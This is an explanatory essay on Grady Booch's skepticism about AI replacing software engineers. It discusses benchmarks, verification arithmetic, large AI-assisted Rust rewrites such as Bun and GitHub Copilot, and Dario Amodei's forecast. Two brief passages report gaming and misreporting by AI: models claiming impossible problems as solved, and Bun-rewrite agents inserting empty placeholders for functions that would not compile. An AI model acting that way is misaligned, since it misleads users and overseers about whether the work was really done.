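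*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests discovery more systematically by having models run experiments in simulated settings and then commit to an answer. On 84 attempts in its frontier tier, the strongest model, Sol, succeeded 71 times, compared with 79 for the benchmark's reference oracle. A model called Flash succeeded 32 times, and a model with 27 billion parameters succeeded 7 times.

Flash failed in a way that supports Booch's interest in memory. One task was group testing, which in its standard form means finding the few contaminated samples in a batch by testing mixtures of them. Flash's success rate fell from 96 percent to 6 percent at the longest level. The individual stages were no harder at that level, but the older records no longer fit into the text that the model could see at once.

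### The tests Booch set

Booch told Marcus that it would be "a momentous shift" if an AI could admit that it did not know how to do something, work out how, and keep trying until it got a reasonable result. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes close to testing this. It puts a player into small game-like environments without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 percent.

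By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. That is most of what Booch asked for, except that models still don't always admit ignorance and sometimes report impossible problems as solved. The developers also had eight months to prepare for this style of game, so the individual environments may have been new to the model while the general type was familiar.

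Booch's other test is whether a system can carry skills from video games into a shipyard or an unfamiliar kitchen. ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about this because all of its environments are on a screen. A cook also has to see accurately every time, and the models are still weak at this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

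The prompts came in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When four attempts across a family all had to succeed, they averaged 85.8 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4 percent. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these rates may not apply to easy questions in general.

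Much of the drop is arithmetic. If each answer has a 97 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, four in a row will all be right about 89 percent of the time.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Errors compound over longer tasks. If a job has 100 independent steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent.

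The odds improve if a checker catches nine errors in ten, never rejects correct work, and sends any failed step back to the model to redo. On each attempt, the model has a 0.99 probability of being right and a 0.001 probability of making an error that the checker misses. The share of passing steps that are right is therefore 0.99 / 0.991, or about 99.9 percent, and the chance that all 100 steps are right rises to about 90 percent. The model is no more accurate than before, and it needs only about one extra attempt in the whole job. If the checker caught only half of the errors, the chance of getting all 100 steps right would be about 60 percent.

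The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time and the checker always misses it, retrying doesn't help. A second copy of the model is a poor checker for this reason, so engineers like to use a different kind of tool.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a small example in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*. LLMs have been known to miscount the *r*s in a word, partly because they take in text in chunks instead of single letters. Brooker points out that such a model can still write a two-line program that counts them correctly. A better LLM could do the counting itself, at about a million times the cost. He treats Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning a long series of moves, the same way. He is less interested in whether an LLM can work through the moves alone than in whether a system built with one can solve the puzzle,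 which such systems have done for several generations of models.

Mathematics has an even stricter checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small, trusted program inside Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter how many mistakes were made while writing it. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant. Kelly and colleagues cite a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem related to the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of how far AI has come even though it still fails at easy tasks.

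All of this supports Booch's view that the design around a model matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from changes to its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and checks. But it weakens his argument when he infers the limits of a system from the flaws of a model. He argued in a conversation with the programmer Kent C. Dodds, summarized in Brapodd's *Software architecture, human judgment and AI's limits with Grady Booch*, that agents, too, remain unreliable narrators. An agent is an LLM that uses tools and acts in many steps, so its reliability depends on what checks those steps as well as on the LLM. An error-prone model can do dependable work where there is a checker that is strict and easy to run, as in mathematics. A theory about a new disease has no such checker, so somebody still has to test it by experiment.

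## Why he says AI will not replace software engineers

Booch programs with LLMs despite his low opinion of them as reasoners. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026), he said that Anthropic's Claude is the AI system he turns to first. He had seen a museum website that maps the social networks of Victorian engineers and wanted something similar, but the site relied on D3, a drawing library he had never used. He asked Cursor, an AI programming tool, for the simplest possible diagram with five nodes, studied the code, and then used plain English to ask for changes.

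Booch told Oxide and Friends that an LLM is like an energetic intern who won't stop talking and needs guidance. He keeps "an air gap" between the model and his production code, meaning he reads what it wrote before he uses it. So he doesn't doubt that the tools are useful, but he disagrees with people who say they will replace engineers.

### Three golden ages

Booch sees the history of software engineering as a series of rises in abstraction, each of which freed programmers from details that used to fill their days. He divides it into three golden ages:

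| Period | What programmers mainly designed with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1940s to late 1970s | Algorithms | Getting machines to do calculations and office work |
| Late 1970s to about 2000 | Objects | The complexity of larger, distributed systems |
| Since about 2000 | Libraries, packages and platforms | Managing, securing and justifying so much software |

In the first age, computers cost more than the people who programmed them, so teams planned at length before using one. Demand still exceeded supply, and by some reports Booch cites, a single air-defense system, SAGE, took up 20 to 30 percent of American programmers. In the third age, a programmer who needs to send messages between machines picks a package that does it. Booch thinks AI coding tools meet a need this age created, because there are now more libraries than anyone can learn, and his trouble with the D3 library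 is a small example.

Programmers have feared for their jobs before. A compiler translates a language such as Fortran into instructions for the machine, and when compilers appeared, people who wrote those instructions by hand insisted that no program could match them. They were wrong, and the industry went on to write far more software. Booch says COBOL was supposed to let business people do without programmers, but it didn't. He expects AI to increase the demand for engineers who can manage complex systems, though he also expects job losses in simple app development and in the upkeep of delivery pipelines, the tools that get software running.

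This history is encouraging but proves little. It contains only a few cases, and in all of them a person still had to design the program. Jobs grew because demand for software rose faster than each programmer's output, which need not happen again. Booch himself points out that the early scares affected a few thousand people, while this one affects millions.

### Where the comparison with compilers breaks down

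A compiler carries out decisions that a programmer has already made. If a library's loan program identifies books by title, the compiler will reproduce that mistake. But if a librarian asks an AI agent for "a program to keep track of our loans", the agent has to choose how to identify a book, because nobody else has. Booch defines architecture by how hard a decision would be to change later, and by that definition the agent is making an architectural choice.

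Booch would say that English works as a programming language only in well-structured domains. He says AI coding tools have trained mostly on problems that people have solved many times, such as web pages for adding and editing records. Building a library catalogue is one such problem, so an agent would probably copy the usual solution and give each book its own number, but there may be no existing solution to copy for a more unusual system.

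Booch's own habits don't fit the comparison with compilers either. He reads the LLM's output because it may contain errors, whereas programmers rarely read a compiler's output because the compiler follows fixed rules that preserve the program's meaning. An agent therefore does more of an engineer's job than a compiler does and needs more supervision.

### The dispute with Amodei

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within six to twelve months AI might be able to do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's current work. Small (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* that Amodei was unsure how fast the change would come. The Pragmatic Engineer's host put a blunter version to Booch, that software engineering would be "automatable in 12 months", which Small attributes in nearly the same words to a social media user. Booch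 called the claim "utter bullshit".

Booch accepted that AI would speed up some of the work, but he said Amodei misunderstood software engineering, in which code is only one means of balancing many forces. Some are technical, such as the speed of light and the limits of known algorithms. Others are economic, legal, ethical or human, such as whether a company can assemble a team. An engineer who can build software that tracks someone's location at every moment, for example, also has to decide whether to build it. Booch said that none of these decisions could be automated. He added that Amodei had a company to promote. That is a reason to check the forecast, but it isn't evidence against it.

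The host had taken Amodei seriously because Amodei's earlier forecast, that AI would soon write about 90 percent of code, seemed to have come true. It had come close at Amodei's own company. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code across the company, compared with about 29 percent of Python functions in a study of American code on GitHub.

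Amodei was talking about the tasks engineers do now, while Booch was talking about the profession's purpose. Evidence that AI can write code therefore doesn't settle whether it can make the expensive design decisions, or who is responsible for the result.

### Two large rewrites

In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a product from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting, and lists several companies that now do it.

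One is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig, and had memory errors of a kind that the compiler for another language, Rust, mostly rejects. Its creator, Sumner (2026), estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers would need about a year to convert it by hand. Instead he ran about 64 copies of Claude at a time and finished in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he had access to an unreleased model.

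Sumner made the two biggest decisions himself: to convert everything at once and to keep the existing architecture. He and Claude then spent three hours on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new version and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, were in a third language, so they could also run on the new version. At one point, agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile, and Sumner fixed this by changing their instructions.

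Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed new code. Sumner says that he read much of it and that AI reviewers checked all of it. Still, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs. In one, a line the program needed was inside a debugging check, which Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of released versions. But the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old version. Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change.

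The project mainly tested coding, since the design already existed. But Booch's "none" was too strong, because the agents did make some smaller design decisions. They worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which the old code often left unstated, and where to move code to avoid circular dependencies among about 100 new components.

GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. That engineer drove most of the work, but a team helped. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the job took about 14.5 weeks and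 128 pull requests (proposed code changes), and that people reviewed the work. GitHub replaced the old code in stages so that it could keep releasing new versions. Sumner had rejected stages because they would require temporary code. Both approaches worked, and choosing between them is the kind of balancing Booch means.

### Disposable and durable software

Booch distinguishes disposable software, which costs almost nothing to replace, from durable software, which is expensive to change and does more harm when it fails. He is delighted for amateurs to make the disposable kind with AI. The podcast host's neighbor, an accountant, had ChatGPT write some scripts for her team, and Booch compared people like her to the hobbyists who bought the first personal computers.

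By Booch's own measure, the rewrites have made the choice of programming language less architectural. Sumner wrote that until very recently a project like Bun could not reverse that choice. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who reacted to the port by saying that languages used to lock a project in and increasingly do not. But the code was replaceable only because the tests recorded what Bun had to do, which made the tests the durable part.

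A rewrite begins with a finished design, so it can't show whether agents could have produced one. OpenAI came closer to testing this when it had its Codex agent build a product from an empty repository. Codex set up the initial structure using a few existing templates, and after five months, guided by three engineers, it had produced about a million lines of code. The agents clearly did some of the design. It is harder to tell whether they did it well, because a bad structure causes problems when somebody later has to change it.

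Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, nevertheless agrees with much of what Booch says about architecture. According to 龙's Chinese-language article *Codex主管Tibo*, Sottiaux thinks that full redesigns that once took years are now far quicker, and that this makes architectural judgment more important. He argues that if engineers draw the boundaries between components well, they can rapidly change the inside of one component without disturbing the rest.

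### Measuring the work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that models were improving rapidly at tasks relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. In METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially after METR added much longer tasks.

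The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. But the horizons depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those estimates would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could instead be about four hours or 23.

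These tasks are largely coding problems with answers that METR can check, but it also set some that depend more on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation, like designing a software system, requires someone to decide what is worth building, though the two tasks are not the same.

The way models are trained gives a reason to expect this unevenness. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding because a computer can check the answers automatically. Newsroom America says it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Architecture has the same difficulty, since a mistake like identifying books by title can go unnoticed for years.

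### What practitioners now find hard

In June 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks and Martin Fowler brought senior engineers and executives together in Switzerland for three days. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that in nearly every session people said the bottleneck had moved from producing code to verifying it. Some teams track time spent writing code separately from time spent waiting on decisions. Their developers produce far more, but projects take as long as ever because decisions are slow. The report relies on the impressions of invited participants, and Thoughtworks sells advice on such problems.

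A simple calculation shows how much faster coding can have so little effect. Suppose that writing code takes a third of the time behind a release, and AI makes it three times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes

2/3 + (1/3)/3 = 7/9 ≈ 0.78

of the time it used to, a saving of 22 percent. Even instant coding would save only a third, and slower decisions about a larger volume of code could wipe that out. The one-third share is an assumption, but the pattern is what Booch would expect if coding is a small part of engineering. The limit would disappear if AI sped up the other two-thirds as well.

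Participants also considered the harness around a model very important. In one refactoring experiment, agents fixed fewer than half of the flaws when they used an ordinary code-checking tool, but about 90 percent when the developers turned the tool's output into step-by-step instructions. Participants agreed that somebody should own these harnesses and be accountable for them, but they did not agree on who.

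The participants thought old government and bank systems were among the best places to use AI. Engineers write tests that capture what the old program does, then analyze the code mathematically, then compare results on real data. This partly answers Booch's complaint that code does not contain the reasons behind it, because a team can preserve a tax system's behavior without knowing why it works that way. But the tests will also preserve rules based on laws that have lapsed, and someone has to know enough to remove them.

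Two of the retreat's findings raise problems for Booch's argument. His air gap depends on human review, but nobody at the retreat could cite data on how many defects human reviewers catch. He also says that engineers need experience to notice when an LLM is wrong, and he gained his over decades of doing the work by hand. Participants feared that if senior engineers work only with agents, junior ones will never acquire that judgment. Booch's advice to concentrate on fundamentals leaves open where beginners will get the practice.

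### Amodei's forecast in December 2026

The six-month mark in Amodei's prediction passed in July, and the twelve-month mark comes in January 2027. METR's judgment tasks suggest that AI cannot yet do all of a software engineer's job. AI was already writing most of the code at Anthropic in January, according to the company figure that Nolan reported. Whether it can do most of the whole job is harder to judge, because that depends on how much of the job is coding, and Amodei did not say how to count.

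He also forecast what AI could do, not how many engineers companies would employ, so continued hiring would not prove him wrong. A better test is how often a change goes from request to release without a person directing the work. "Most" would describe the whole job only if more than half of all changes were made that way.
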